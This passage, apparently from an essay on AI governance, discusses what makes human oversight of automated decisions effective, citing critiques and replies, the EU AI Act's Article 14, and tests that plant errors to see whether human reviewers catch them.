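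One reply to Green is to specify what makes oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Zalando's pricing managers, who approved thousands of discounts in a batch, had the power to change them but lacked the relevant information. Loan officers who re-entered data to get a loan approved were well informed, but their intentions didn't fit the role because the bank paid them for volume. TechDispatch (2025) likewise warns against assuming that operators know what to do, can do it, and have fitting intentions.

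Gaube and colleagues reply in effect that Green's critique applies best to a single person checking individual outputs. They judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, and their account of it also includes people who watch for patterns across many cases and others who enforce the rules. A reviewer who can't tell whether one loan refusal was wrong may still notice that refusals in one district have doubled. Looking for patterns works better with thousands of loans than with three acquisitions. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

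The disagreement is more about what a law should require than about the evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law assumes oversight is effective and should require tests of it. This proposal is close to Green's demand for evidence, and it keeps the human reviewer wherever the reviewer passes the test.

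Tests that plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them are hardest to design when people disagree about the right decision. For example, nobody can objectively mark a judgment about whether a family deserves an exception to a housing rule. An agency can still put a wrong income figure in the family's file, or delete any mention of a disability, and see whether the official who signs the decision notices.
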